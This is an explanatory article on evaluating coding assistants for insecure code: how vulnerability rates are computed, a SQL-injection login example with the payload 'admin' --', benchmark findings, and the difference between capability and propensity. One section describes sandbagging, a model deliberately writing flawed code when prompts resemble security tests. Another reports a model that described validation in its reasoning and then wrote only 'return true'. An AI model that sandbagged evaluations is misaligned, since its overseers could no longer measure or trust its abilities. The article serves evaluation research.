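# Separating propensity from capability when evaluating coding assistants for insecure code

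## How insecure code from coding assistants is counted

A coding assistant is a language model that people use to write code. It may complete lines in an editor, answer requests in a chat window, or act as an agent that reads and changes the files of a whole project. The code these assistants write often works but contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner never intended. Since 2021, researchers have measured how often this happens, usually as a percentage. That percentage depends on the tasks they chose, how they looked for flaws, and what they divided by. It does not show why a model wrote insecure code, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

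### A login query written two ways

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a Python function that looks up a user at login. The application keeps its users in a database and sends it commands in SQL, the standard database language. For each user it stores a name and a hash, which is a scrambled form of the password. One way to write the function is to join the user's input into the text of the SQL command:

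```python
def find_user(db, name, pw_hash):
    query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
             "' AND pw_hash = '" + pw_hash + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

The alternative is a parameterised query, in which question marks hold the places of the values and the program hands the values to the database separately:

```python
def find_user(db, name, pw_hash):
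    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND pw_hash = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name, pw_hash)).fetchone()
```

A functional test checks that code does what the developer asked for. Here it might add a user called alice to a test database, then check that the function returns her id for the right password and nothing for a wrong one. Both versions pass. Now an attacker types `admin' --` into the name field. With the joined version, the database receives this command:

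```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' --' AND pw_hash = '...'
```

Two hyphens start a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the password check and returns the administrator's id. With the parameterised version, the database treats the same characters as part of a username and finds no matching user.

Ordinary test data rarely exposes the difference, although testing with the name O'Brien would crash the joined version because of the apostrophe. The secure version is no harder to write and is slightly shorter. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) shows the same pattern in Java and warns that some parts of an SQL query cannot take parameters and need other protection.

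### How researchers find the flaw

Researchers need shared names for flaws to compare results, and most use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public, numbered catalogue of types of software weakness. SQL injection, the flaw in the joined query, is number 89, listed in MITRE's *CWE-89* as "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". The catalogue is a tree running from very general categories to specific variants. CWE-89 is at a middle level, specific enough to suggest ways to detect and prevent the weakness. MITRE also publishes a list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and many studies draw their tasks from it.

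Static analysis searches code for vulnerabilities without running it. An analyser applies a set of rules, one of which might match any SQL command that a program assembles from user input. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) illustrated this in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* with a login page much like the example above. They had the assistant GitHub Copilot complete the page, then ran the analyser CodeQL on the result. CodeQL reported that a user could insert malicious SQL into the query.

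A dynamic security test runs the code against an attack. For the login function, the test would call `find_user` with the name `admin' --` and a wrong password, and fail the code if it returned an id. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) preferred this approach because it catches code that behaves insecurely rather than code that resembles an insecure pattern. They used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small tasks in five programming languages. Each task has a functional test, a security test and two reference solutions, one that passes both tests and one that passes only the functional test.

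Static analysis remains the more common method. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 secure-coding benchmarks, nine of which rely on a static analyser alone. CWEval and one other use custom tests. The remaining four use human reviewers, a second language model as judge (in one case alongside an analyser), or fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. All of these methods make errors. For instance, an analyser misses weaknesses for which it has no rule, and a dynamic test covers only the attacks its author thought of.

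### Three rates from the same 100 outputs

Once each output has a verdict on function and a verdict on security, there are several ways to turn the verdicts into a percentage. Take an invented assistant that attempts 100 tasks once each, with these results:

| | No vulnerability found | Vulnerability found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Does not work | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

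The vulnerability rate is the share of all outputs in which a test or reviewer finds a vulnerability, here 56%. The secure-and-working rate is the share of all tasks on which the code passes both the functional tests and the security tests, here 30%. The insecure share of working code is the share of working solutions that fail the security tests, here 50 of 80, or 62.5%. If p outputs work and b of those are also secure, the insecure share is (p − b)/p. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, call this the conditional vulnerability rate. They also track the functionality-security gap, which is the share that works minus the share that works securely, here 80 minus 30, or 50 percentage points.

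These numbers can move in different directions. If an update lets the assistant finish ten of the 14 broken but harmless outputs, and all ten now work but contain a flaw, the vulnerability rate rises to 66% and the insecure share to 60 of 90, about 67%, while the secure-and-working rate stays at 30%. Someone who looked only at the vulnerability rate would conclude that the assistant had become worse at security, although it solves as many tasks safely as before. A low vulnerability rate can also make an assistant look better at security than it is. An assistant that returned an empty function for every task would have a vulnerability rate of zero, but its secure-and-working rate would also be zero, and its insecure share would be undefined because there would be no working code to divide by.

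Researchers who sample a model many times on the same task can also calculate its chance of success over several attempts. If b of n samples are both working and secure, the chance that k samples drawn at random include at least one of them is 1 − C(n − b, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. Suppose the assistant writes the login function 100 times and five versions are both working and secure. A developer who takes a single answer has a 5% chance of getting one of those five, and a random draw of 50 answers has about a 97% chance of including at least one. The single-attempt figure is closer to what a developer gets in practice, while the 50-attempt figure is closer to what the model can produce.

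*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted development and found that they differ in their terms, threat assumptions and evaluation methods. A headline such as "60% insecure" could therefore refer to any of the rates above.

### From Copilot to the models of 2026

GitHub released Copilot as a preview in June 2021, and Pearce and colleagues tested it that summer. They wrote 89 scenarios, each a short unfinished program, and requested up to 25 completions for each one. This gave 1,689 usable programs, about 40% of them vulnerable. The total combines three experiments:

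- In 54 scenarios covering 18 weaknesses from MITRE's top 25, 477 of 1,084 programs were vulnerable (44%).
- In 17 versions of one SQL task with small changes to the prompt, the count was 152 of 407 (37%).
- In 18 hardware-design scenarios, it was 56 of 198 (28%).

On the three SQL injection scenarios in the main set, Copilot wrote vulnerable code in 33 of 57 programs.

The 40% figure is widely cited, often without the study's design. Pearce and colleagues built their scenarios so that "a naive functional response could contain a CWE", and they checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted. When a completion broke off before the dangerous query ran, they counted it as safe. They did not test whether the programs worked, so nobody can calculate from their data how many were both secure and working. The figure is a vulnerability rate on tasks designed to allow weaknesses,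 not an estimate of how much of the code Copilot's users accepted was insecure.

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) reran the Python scenarios with a newer Copilot and found that results changed unevenly across tasks. On one SQL task, a web page that unsubscribes an email address, the count of vulnerable programs fell from 8 of 12 to 0 of 16. On another, a function that saves a message to a database, it rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27. Overall, the newer Copilot produced insecure code less often than in the first study, in up to 27.25% of cases according to *SandboxEval* (2025).

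Models have since become far better at writing code that works. In July 2026 Ilya Kabanov published a test of four recent ones: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kabanov founded a small research lab called The Weather Report and formerly managed cloud AI safety and security at Google, according to IT Ops Query's *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps*. *Capability Without Security* covers 200 tasks from two published benchmarks. CyberSecEval uses short snippets, while SusVibes places the model inside real open-source projects, at points where developers once introduced a vulnerability.

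Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the four models solved 83% to 95% of tasks correctly, against 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Models reproduced vulnerabilities that had been public knowledge before their training. On one benchmark, the model with the most correct code ranked last for security.

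Kabanov also tried to close the gap:

- A security reminder, a general instruction to follow good security practice, added 1 to 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks.
- Asking the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.
- Requiring a threat model first, that is, a list of ways an attacker might abuse the feature, raised the secure-and-working rate to between 43% and 49%.
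- A separate security review after the code was written brought it to between 47% and 56%, at four to five times the computing cost.

In several cases that Kabanov audited, a model's planning notes named the exact defence and the code that followed left it out.

Checkmarx initiated and paid for the study, and it has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells application security tools. Its page about the study, *The Weather Report*, quotes the report's statement that Kabanov's lab kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions. Both benchmarks are public, so other researchers can rerun them. The page also describes the central figure differently, giving 24% to 36% as the secure share of *working* code. On that reading, the secure-and-working rate would be lower, between 20% (24% of 83%) and 34% (36% of 95%). Lagonsin's account is probably right, because it describes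 the later figures, up to 56%, as secure-and-working scores too.

Results on newer models are somewhat better. In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues reported on 32 models from seven families, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came out in July and August. They took 100 samples per task, 380,800 programs in all, using prompts that did not mention security. In every family, the newest flagship model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest one did, but no family closed the gap between how often code worked and how often it was both working and secure. That gap was 30 points for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's flagship models, however, gained in function almost as fast as in security, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still had a gap of 28 points. Commercial testing has produced similar results. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026)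 put the average security pass rate at 56% in July, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, reported in October that Claude and GPT-6 models led the ranking.

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both of the larger studies. On CWEval, about 94% of its answers worked and about 66% were also secure, so some 30% of its working code was insecure. In Kabanov's test, no model produced secure, working code more than 36% of the time without extra help, and two-thirds to three-quarters of the working code contained the flaw. Since the model is the same, most of the difference must come from the tasks and the way each study detected flaws. Any figure for how insecure Gemini's code is therefore applies only to a particular test.

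### Three explanations for the same rate

Suppose an assistant inserts user input directly into the SQL string in 60 of 100 answers to the login request. There are at least three possible explanations for that count.

The assistant may be unable to write the parameterised version for this task, however much help it gets. If so, the remedy is to train it in security skills, with examples of the weaknesses it gets wrong.

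Or the assistant may be able to write the secure version but tend to produce the joined one when a request mentions only the function. Teaching it more about SQL injection would then change little, and the developer would need to make the secure version the default. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, uses the term "knowledge-actuation gap" for failures to apply known security principles in code. Kabanov's audited cases look like this, but they do not rule out inability, because naming a defence in a plan is easier than implementing it correctly.

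The third possibility is prompt framing, meaning that the wording of the request or the code around it pushed the assistant toward the joined version, and a different request for the same function would have produced the safe one. The people who write the prompts or build the tools that add context to them would then need to make the fix. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested such a fix by giving a model written security requirements selected for each task. On one benchmark, the share of tasks that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The secure-and-working rate did not improve significantly, mostly because the stricter code failed functional tests that assumed values the task did not state.

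## What it means for a model to be able to write secure code

If 40 of an assistant's 100 login functions use a parameterised query, the assistant can write one, at least for this task. Ability is harder to judge when a model fails every time with one prompt but succeeds with another, or when it describes a flaw correctly in its notes and then leaves it in the code. Whether an evaluator attributes a vulnerability rate to inability may therefore depend on how they define ability.

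### Capability as a lower bound

Capability is what a model can do under the most favourable conditions tested. Researchers call the search for those conditions elicitation, which includes trying better prompts, hints and repeated attempts. Suppose a tester sends the login request to a model in three forms, 100 times each. The model gives 40 secure, working answers to the plain request, 55 when the prompt adds a security reminder, and 90 when it adds an oracle hint, which names the weakness under test (here SQL injection). The model's measured capability on this task is then 90%. The 40% describes its behaviour by default, when the prompt asks only for a function.

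Let E be the set of methods the tester tried, and let s(e) be the share of the model's answers that are both secure and working with method e. Measured capability is the largest s(e) over all e in E. Trying another method can raise that maximum but never lower it, so it is a lower bound on what the model could do. A tester who gets ninety secure answers knows that the model can write the query securely, but a tester who gets none knows only that the methods tried so far did not produce one.

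In practice the tester has only estimates of each s(e), and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Testers usually correct for this by choosing the best method on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. The help given to the model also must not include the answer, because if the prompt contains the parameterised query, the model only has to copy it. A capability figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the methods used to obtain it.

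### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists made a similar distinction for people decades ago. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) traces it to Lee Cronbach, who divided the tests that employers give job candidates into two groups. Tests of maximum performance measure how well people do at their best. Tests of typical performance investigate, in Cronbach's words, "not what the person can do but what he does".

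In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied the idea to supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items a cashier scanned per shift and the number of entries the cashier had to void. They measured maximum performance by testing the same cashiers' speed and accuracy in several short timed periods. The two measures were only weakly related, so a manager who picked the fastest cashiers in the timed test would often have missed the fastest ones on an ordinary day. Across later studies of various jobs and tasks, the correlation between typical and maximum performance averages about 0.42, where 1 would mean that one measure predicts the other perfectly.

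Sackett and his colleagues explained the gap by motivation. In a short test, people know that someone is watching and try hard, so differences in their results mostly reflect ability. On an ordinary shift, results also depend on how hard each person tries. Klehe and Anderson tested this in *Working Hard and Working Smart* with 138 people who looked up product prices on two retailers' websites. Under maximum-performance conditions, people tried harder, and their results correlated less with effort and more with ability.

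For a coding assistant, the default condition corresponds to the ordinary shift and elicitation to the timed test. The analogy is imperfect because a better prompt may work by supplying information, as an oracle hint does, rather than by increasing the model's effort. The lesson about method applies more directly. Sackett concluded in 2007 that hardly any studies had compared typical and maximum performance fairly, which requires measuring both in the same way, at the same level of detail and at the same time. Klehe and Latham found that most field studies had measured maximum performance in a different situation or on a different skill. A fair comparison for an assistant would use one model version, one set of tasks and one security test, and change only the prompt.

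### Four parts of the skill

Writing the login function securely involves several things that a model could get wrong separately:

- It has to recognise that a security requirement applies, although the request never mentions attackers.
- It has to know a defence, such as a parameterised query.
- It has to implement that defence correctly in the language and project at hand.
- The function still has to return the right user for the right password.

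Suppose a model recognises the security requirement half the time. When it does, it identifies the right defence 95% of the time, implements it correctly in 90% of those cases, and keeps the function working in 90% of the correct implementations. Its secure-and-working rate is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 38%. An oracle hint removes the need to recognise the requirement and doubles the rate to 77%. More training in writing parameterised queries could raise the 38% to at most 43%, which would require perfect implementation.

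A model may write secure code without first recognising a threat. If most database queries in its training data were parameterised, it may write parameterised queries out of habit. Secure output is therefore evidence that a model can produce such code, but weaker evidence that it understands security well enough to handle an unfamiliar weakness.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model writes the login function securely in one attempt out of twenty. Sackett described maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand. He said he could make seven of ten basketball free throws when he concentrated, so a lucky run of ten would not count as his maximum. By that standard, one success shows that the model can write the secure version, but not that it can do so reliably. One success in 20 is also compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, and even zero successes would be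 compatible with a rate of up to 14%. It is therefore sensible to report the rate together with the number of attempts. To benefit from one secure version in twenty, a developer needs a good security test to pick it out.

A model that succeeds only after an oracle hint has shown that it knows the defence and can implement it, but not that it can find the requirement itself. A description of its capability should include both facts, because the hint is rarely available in practice. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may neither recognise a security concern nor think to specify it. A tester can also ask the model to list the security requirements before it writes any code. If SQL injection appears on the list and the code then avoids it, the model needed a prompt to look for risks but did not need them named.

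A model may also spot a flaw in review but be unable to repair it, in which case it has not shown that it can write secure code. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, describes a study by Chong and colleagues in which GPT-4o tried to fix its own C programs and frequently added new vulnerabilities to code that had been safe. As with other tests, a model's repair success rate is only a lower bound on its capability, because it may do better with a different prompt. Livshits also summarises work by Yan and colleagues in which models that follow instructions well repaired code better when given an explanation of an analyser's warning instead of the raw warning.

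A login function that rejects every user is immune to SQL injection, but it doesn't work. The secure-and-working rate counts it as a failure, usually correctly. However, the functional test itself can be wrong, as in the earlier experiment on written security requirements, where it expected unstated values. Someone therefore has to review these failures before attributing them to the model.

### A model that withholds its ability

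All of this assumes that the best score anyone obtains is reasonably close to what the model can do. Psychologists make the same assumption about people who, as Klehe and Anderson put it, are aware of the instruction to do their best and accept it. Evaluators cannot assume that a model accepts that instruction.

Training could lead a model to build queries by joining strings whenever a prompt resembles a security test. AI safety researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Reminders and hints would make the prompt look even more like a test, so the score would stay low under every method. The results would match those of a model that had never learned about parameterised queries. The score would still be a correct lower bound on the model's capability, but far too low to be useful.

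Evidence from outside the test could distinguish the two models. The sandbagging model might write parameterised queries in ordinary work, or its internal activations might differ when it produces the flawed version. A little further training might also restore the secure code quickly, although the training could have taught the skill rather than uncovered it. The need for outside evidence is a limit of behavioural tests in general and does not imply that any current assistant sandbags.

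### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

Recognizing vulnerable code is the easiest part of the skill to test separately, and early results were poor. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, sent 300 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Every question contained vulnerable code but asked about something else. In one, a developer wanted to remove stray characters from a list of web addresses, and the code also switched off the check of each site's security certificate. All three models fixed the characters without mentioning the disabled check.

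For half of the questions, replies from forum users had pointed out the flaw, and the models warned about it 22% to 40% of the time. For the other half, nobody had pointed out the flaw and the researchers had rewritten the code to make it less familiar. The models warned about only 12% to 17% of those. These figures measure how often the models, which date from 2023 and 2024, volunteered a warning. A model that doesn't mention the flaw when a developer asks about stray characters might still find it if asked to look.

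Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, made that request. Their main experiment, published in April, measured generation. They gave 500 prompts to seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. There were 100 prompts each on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and the handling of user input. Their own detector, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. Rates ranged by model from 48.4% for Gemini to 62.4% for GPT-4o, and by category from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, a security company.

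COBALT looks for suspicious patterns and passes some of them to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions. A typical target is the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, n = 2³⁰ + 1 makes the product wrap around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and may write more than a billion numbers into them. Z3 found such values for 1,055 programs, about 30% of the total, and COBALT flagged the others from patterns alone. Blain and Noiseux also chose seven findings to attack, and six of the attacks worked.

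The paper calls the Z3 findings "proven", but the proof shows only that some value of n breaks the expression, not that an attacker can get that value into the program. It also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On common 64-bit systems, C does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, and the same n causes no wraparound.

For the review experiment, they used 250 programs that five models had written from an older set of 50 prompts. COBALT had flagged 162 of the programs and Z3 had confirmed 90. They returned 89 of the confirmed programs to the models that wrote them (one request timed out) and asked for a security review, in which the models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. They also tried the same 50 prompts with a system prompt that told the models to apply security best practices and guard against integer overflow.

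| Model | Flagged, plain prompt | Flagged, security prompt | Own confirmed flaws recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% | 12 of 18 |
| All five | 64.8% | 60.8% | 70 of 89 (78.7%) |

Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models know how to find these flaws but fail to apply that knowledge when they write code. They contrast 78.7% recognition with 55.8% vulnerable output, but these figures come from different prompt sets and partly different models. For the older set, the matching figures are 64.8% flagged and 36% confirmed. The denominators also differ, since vulnerable output is a share of all programs and recognition is a share of flawed programs.

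A larger problem is that Blain and Noiseux report reviews only of flawed programs, so the models' false alarm rate is unknown. A model that answered "vulnerable" to everything would score 89 out of 89. Reviewing ability should be measured by the difference between the share of flawed programs a model flags and the share of secure programs it flags. If the five models also flagged 79% of secure programs, their reviews would not help distinguish secure programs from flawed ones.

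The effect of the security prompt is also hard to interpret. The prompt reduced the number of flagged programs from 162 to 152, and results for memory allocation hardly changed even though it named integer overflow. Perhaps the models could not turn the instruction into a correct check, or they added checks that COBALT does not accept. Comparing COBALT with other tools raises a similar doubt. Semgrep and Bandit, two common analysers, together flagged 19 of the 250 programs, and CodeQL found none of the 90 confirmed flaws. Blain and Noiseux argue that those tools cannot do the necessary arithmetic. The same gap would also appear if COBALT were stricter than most security engineers. Expert review of a random sample of its findings would help to settle this.

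TOSSS, the benchmark by Damie and colleagues, has the control that the review experiment lacks. Each question shows a model two versions of a real function, one from before a security fix and one from after it, in random order. Since every pair contains one secure version, a model gains nothing by judging all code insecure, and guessing scores 0.5. Fourteen models each answered 500 questions in C or C++ and 500 in Java. When asked only which version they preferred, the models averaged 0.756 in C/C++ and 0.740 in Java. When asked for the more secure version, they scored slightly higher, at 0.777 and 0.770. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.83 and 0.89 with both prompts and in both language groups.

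Most of these models can therefore tell fixed code from vulnerable code well above chance, but how they do it is less certain. Many fixes add a check, so a general preference for code with more checks would earn a good score, and the models may have seen some of the public fixes during training. Mistral Large scored close to chance, with 0.48 and 0.49 without the mention of security and 0.55 and 0.59 with it, although a Mistral Large model had recognised all 17 of its own flaws in the review experiment. The versions and the flaws may differ between the studies, but we would expect this pattern from a model that calls most code vulnerable.

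Damie and colleagues argue that a model must be able to choose secure code before it can generate it, so a model that fails at choosing, the easier task, is unlikely to succeed at generating. This argument is weaker for code that a model writes securely out of habit. A model could use parameterised queries in every database function and still misjudge a subtle memory fix in an unfamiliar project. It is weaker still to infer from a high score on choosing that a model can generate secure code, because the score does not show whether the model can implement the defence.

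### From knowing the defence to working code

A model can also name a defence and then fail to include it in its code. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, studied this in four models small enough to run on a laptop (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The models wrote C++ functions for 166 sections of public requirements documents and explained their reasoning before each function. Each model did this once with a general prompt and once with a prompt that asked for secure, defensive code.

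The secure prompt raised the share of reasoning steps about security from 7% to 18%. The increase was no larger for requirements involving passwords, permissions or similar matters than for the rest, which suggests that the models were responding mainly to the prompt. Among functions that had a body and some reasoning, the share containing a recognisable check also rose, from 23% to 39%. But half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check had none that the researchers' keyword test could find. In one case, a model explained how it would validate a web page and scan it for harmful content, then wrote a function containing only comments and `return true`.

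The keyword test can miss an unusual check, and it accepts any check, even if it is not the one in the reasoning. The more informative result is that little of the code worked. More than a quarter of the functions were empty or placeholders, and only 1% to 22% of the assembled files compiled, depending on the model. After two rounds of repair with compiler errors as feedback, more than 80% of sections were still unusable for the three models that benefited most. Inability is a plausible explanation for missing checks in models this small, since they often could not write the function itself. These results are still a lower bound on the models' ability, because Mahmud and colleagues skipped the design step that normally precedes coding. They suggest that a model given the data structures first might do better.

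Larger coding agents, which read files, run commands and revise their work over many steps, mostly produce working functions. To find out what agents lack when their working code is insecure, Wang and colleagues compared GPT 5.6 Sol with the much weaker Qwen 3.5 35B on feature requests in real projects. They kept only the tasks for which both agents wrote working code, and annotated three behaviours in the record of each agent's work: planning for a security concern, coding a control against it, and testing the result. They counted a behaviour as on target if it addressed the weakness that the benchmark tested for. Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT to plan and test effectively for the unstated security requirement, and often stopped once the functional tests passed.

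They then correlated the differences between the two agents in each behaviour with the differences in their security results, task by task. The correlation was 0.65 for coding, 0.50 for planning and 0.19 for testing. The coding correlation is unsurprising because an agent that implements the right control will usually pass the test for it. The planning correlation is more informative and fits the idea that recognition is a bottleneck, but it comes from two agents that differ in many other ways.

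Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence by training Qwen on two sets of examples. The first had 1,670 examples, all of them coding tasks, some focused on security. The second had 1,648, including 95 of security planning and 110 of writing security tests. On AutoBaxBench, where agents build web applications from scratch, Qwen produced secure, working code on 18.5% of tasks before this training, 24.1% after training on the first set, and 32.2% after training on the second.

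Part of each gain came from better coding in general. The share of working code that was secure helps separate this from gains in security. That share was 55% both before training and after training on secure coding examples alone, so those examples made Qwen a better programmer without making its working code safer. The share rose to 68% when training also included about 200 planning and testing examples, in which the model looks for risks and tests for them.

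A further stage used the model as its own teacher. The student receives the ordinary request and starts writing. The teacher is the same model with the same partial answer, plus hints about the weakness in its prompt. At every token (a word or piece of a word), training moves the student's probabilities for what comes next towards the teacher's. No stronger model supplies the answers at this stage, although the earlier examples did come from stronger models. To the extent that this works, the model learns to do without hints what it could already do with them.

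The results varied by task. On AutoBaxBench, the secure-and-working rate reached 32.9%, barely above the previous stage. On PatchEval-Gen, a set of feature requests in existing projects, the rate after all the training was 15.3%, against 13.3% for untrained Qwen, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. The model may be unable to implement the defence on these tasks even when it knows the weakness, or the hints may not have been good enough to bring out that ability.

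Wang and colleagues also tested types of weakness that had not appeared in training. On 78 such tasks from SusVibes, the secure-and-working rate rose from 7.7% to 19.2%, and the rate of working solutions, secure or not, rose from 20.5% to 38.5%. If the secure share of working code had stayed at its original 37.5%, the secure-and-working rate would have risen only to 14.4%. Somewhat more than half of the gain therefore came from writing more code that works, and the rest from making a larger share of it secure.

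## What it means for a model to tend toward insecure code

Propensity is what a model tends to do, under stated conditions, when it could do otherwise. For example, a model might write the login function securely in 90 of 100 answers after an oracle hint, but in only 40 of 100 after the plain request. It can usually produce the secure version, but without the hint it often does not. Propensity and capability correspond to typical and maximum performance in people.

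### A tendency under stated conditions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also distinguish propensity from capability in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026). They point out that a model can have a capability without the matching propensity. For example, it may know how to make a bioweapon and still refuse to explain it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes propensities as the behaviours a model may show while completing a task.

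Meta's report assesses only one propensity, a tendency toward lapses in honesty, where a model's output contradicts what it has learned. A wrong answer counts as such a lapse only if the model has learned the right one. Similarly, a missing safeguard is evidence of a tendency to omit it only if the model could have included it. In the login example, the model could have avoided about 50 of its 60 failures, assuming the hint never makes an otherwise secure answer insecure. The cause of the other ten is unknown.

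Some of those 50 may still reflect an inability to spot the threat, because the hint names it. If the model mentions SQL injection when first asked to list the security requirements, it could have spotted the threat but did not do so unasked, so the failure reflects a tendency.

The conditions include the prompt, the programming language, the surrounding code and the tools available, so a rate measured in a chat window may not hold for a coding agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give several reasons to expect a difference. An agent receives long, messy inputs from many sources, acts through tools and responds to the results, and the software around the model structures its reasoning. They call their case preliminary and the question open. They mainly criticize tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. Coding benchmarks avoid part of this problem because the model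 writes the code instead of predicting what it would write, but a benchmark of short functions still leaves out the files, tools and test results that an agent would see.

### Habits, priorities and unstated requirements

At least three things could lead a capable model to write the joined query by default. One is habit. A model learns to program by predicting existing code and picks up common patterns, including unsafe ones. Blain and Noiseux explain their memory-allocation results by noting that C code on the internet rarely protects the multiplication inside `malloc` against overflow, and the models leave out the protection too. *GoodVibe* (2026), which proposes a way to make secure code more likely without an explicit request, points to insecure, incomplete and context-dependent code in the training data. Context-dependent code may be safe where it was written but unsafe elsewhere. For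 example, joining two fixed strings into a query is harmless, but joining a fixed string with user input is dangerous.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also argues that models reproduce the security flaws in public code. It cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models differed little and made broadly the same errors. Shared training data would explain this similarity, but so would tasks that were hard for all nine models. Tracing particular flaws to particular training examples would be stronger evidence.

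Another possible cause is that training prioritises code that works. Jha and colleagues argue that models learn to produce code that runs and satisfies the literal request, which usually doesn't mention security. The resulting code may lack a check or include one with weak settings. If this is the cause, the model should write the secure version when it takes no extra work and drop it when it makes the task harder to finish. A parameterised query takes no extra work, so habit seems a better explanation for the query built by joining strings. The priority on working code more plausibly explains why a model would leave out an elaborate permission check, which might cause a functional test to fail.

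The third possibility is that the model does not bring up a requirement that nobody stated. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet such requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that stated some and left out others. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average compared with stating it.

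Models met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. None of the tasks involved writing secure code, but many security requirements are also conditional. A query needs parameters when a value comes from outside the program, and a page needs a permission check when it shows private data. So we would expect models to miss these requirements fairly often.

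None of the three causes implies an intention to harm. A propensity is a regularity in what a model produces, and "priority" here means only that training rewarded one result more than another. Experiments can partly separate the causes. Putting the request in a project whose other queries are all parameterised should weaken a habit of joining strings. Adding security tests to the functional tests an agent must pass should change its priorities. Asking the model to list security requirements should help most when its only problem was not raising them.

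### A curve for capability and a curve for propensity

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned the idea of a tendency into a quantity that can be estimated from test results. They started from item response theory, a statistical approach to tests that gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

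P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ rises in an S shape from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and the slope a sets how sharply that chance changes near that point.

A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless chooser takes the third and a very cautious one takes the first. They therefore give each question a lower limit L and an upper limit U, with an "ideal band" between them, and multiply a curve that rises at L by one that falls at U:

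P = A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)).

The factor A is needed because the product of the two curves is too low. For a band from −1 to 2 with slope 1, each curve has the value σ(1.5), about 0.82, at the centre (0.5), so without A the probability there would be only 0.67. For a narrower band it would be lower still. Another of the paper's examples shows why this makes little sense. A model has to pick the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it holds $200, only a strong preference does. A model with no colour preference should get both questions right every time.

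They correct this in two steps. First, they replace the slope a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band. This makes the slope much steeper for narrow bands and barely changes it for wide ones. Second, they set A = 1/σ(a′r)², which makes the probability exactly 1 at the centre.

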